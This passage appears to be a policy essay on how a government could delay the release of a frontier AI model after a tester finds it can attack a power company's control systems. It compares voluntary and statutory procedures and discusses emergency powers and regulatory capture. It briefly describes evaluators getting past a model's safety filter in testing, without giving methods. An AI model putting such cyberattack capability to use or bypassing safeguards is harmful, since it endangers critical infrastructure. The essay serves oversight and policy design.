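Suppose a government tester finds on 1 March that a model due for release on 11 March can break into a power company's control systems without human help.

Under the current voluntary scheme, the tester tells the developer what it finds. The developer might add a safeguard and launch on time, or postpone the launch. It might also argue that the public version will be safe because the tester had a version with reduced safeguards. If the tester disagrees, it can alert the White House but cannot stop the release. Officials might then call the chief executive or impose export controls.

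Suppose the company delays the model's release after such a call. It might say only that it needs more time for safety work. SB 53 requires it to summarise its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases the model, but a dangerous test result is not necessarily a reportable incident. Congress would learn of the result only if somebody volunteered it. Even if the engineers fixed the problem, voters would not know that the government had intervened, or whether it would treat a rival the same way.

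Under a statute with the safeguards above, the case could go as follows:

1. **By 2 March** the tester has repeated the attack and sent a written finding to the company, the regulator and the inspector.
2. **On 4 March** the company proposes a filter to block such attacks. A second evaluator, assigned by the regulator, still gets through in three of 20 attempts.
3. **On 6 March** the regulator orders the company to hold the release for up to 30 days. The order gives reasons and explains what the company must fix. Cleared committee staff receive the full file. A public notice names the model, the type of risk, the legal authority and the expiry date, but leaves out how the attack works.
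4. **By 13 March** a judge hears the company's challenge, partly in private, and decides that the evidence supports the order.
5. **On 25 March** a stronger filter stops every attempt. The regulator lifts the order in writing, and the company releases the model two weeks late.
6. **By the end of June** the inspector publishes a report on whether everyone followed the rules and whether officials had treated similar models alike.

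In the statutory case, the company loses two weeks of sales and criminals get a hint about what the model can do. The judge might also have found the evidence weak and let the launch go ahead, perhaps wrongly. But each official's decision has a name, a date and a reason attached.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the secretary could block the model before 11 March, but no judge would review the evidence that month and the public might not see the first order. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to win in court before launch day. This is possible because judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but the department would have very little time to prepare a detailed case.

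### Delay and capture

Emergency powers can let officials act first and justify themselves soon afterwards, which addresses the main objection to such rules, that paperwork would delay the response to a dangerous model. Under FISA, the attorney general can authorise urgent surveillance immediately if the government applies to the court within seven days. The statutory timetable also lets the regulator issue its order on the first day if waiting would be dangerous. Writing down the reasons takes perhaps a few hours, and officials who cannot do so may lack a good reason to act.

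A more serious version of the objection is that a statute cannot anticipate every danger. The July FRONTIER Act defines frontier models by computing power and lets the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Legislators could let the regulator lower it after public comment, with a quicker temporary procedure for emergencies.

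The other common objection is regulatory capture. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. High thresholds partly address this objection. The FRONTIER Act would require only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire licensed evaluators, so the requirement would burden the largest companies most.

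It is harder to prevent companies from capturing their overseers, because evaluators, regulators and committee staff may all hope to work for the same few companies. Requiring overseers to wait before taking such jobs would help, though it would deter some good candidates. Overseers should also answer to different people. A company might win over the commerce secretary fairly easily, but it would still have to win over a judge with a lifetime appointment, legislators from the opposing party and an inspector whom the secretary cannot dismiss.
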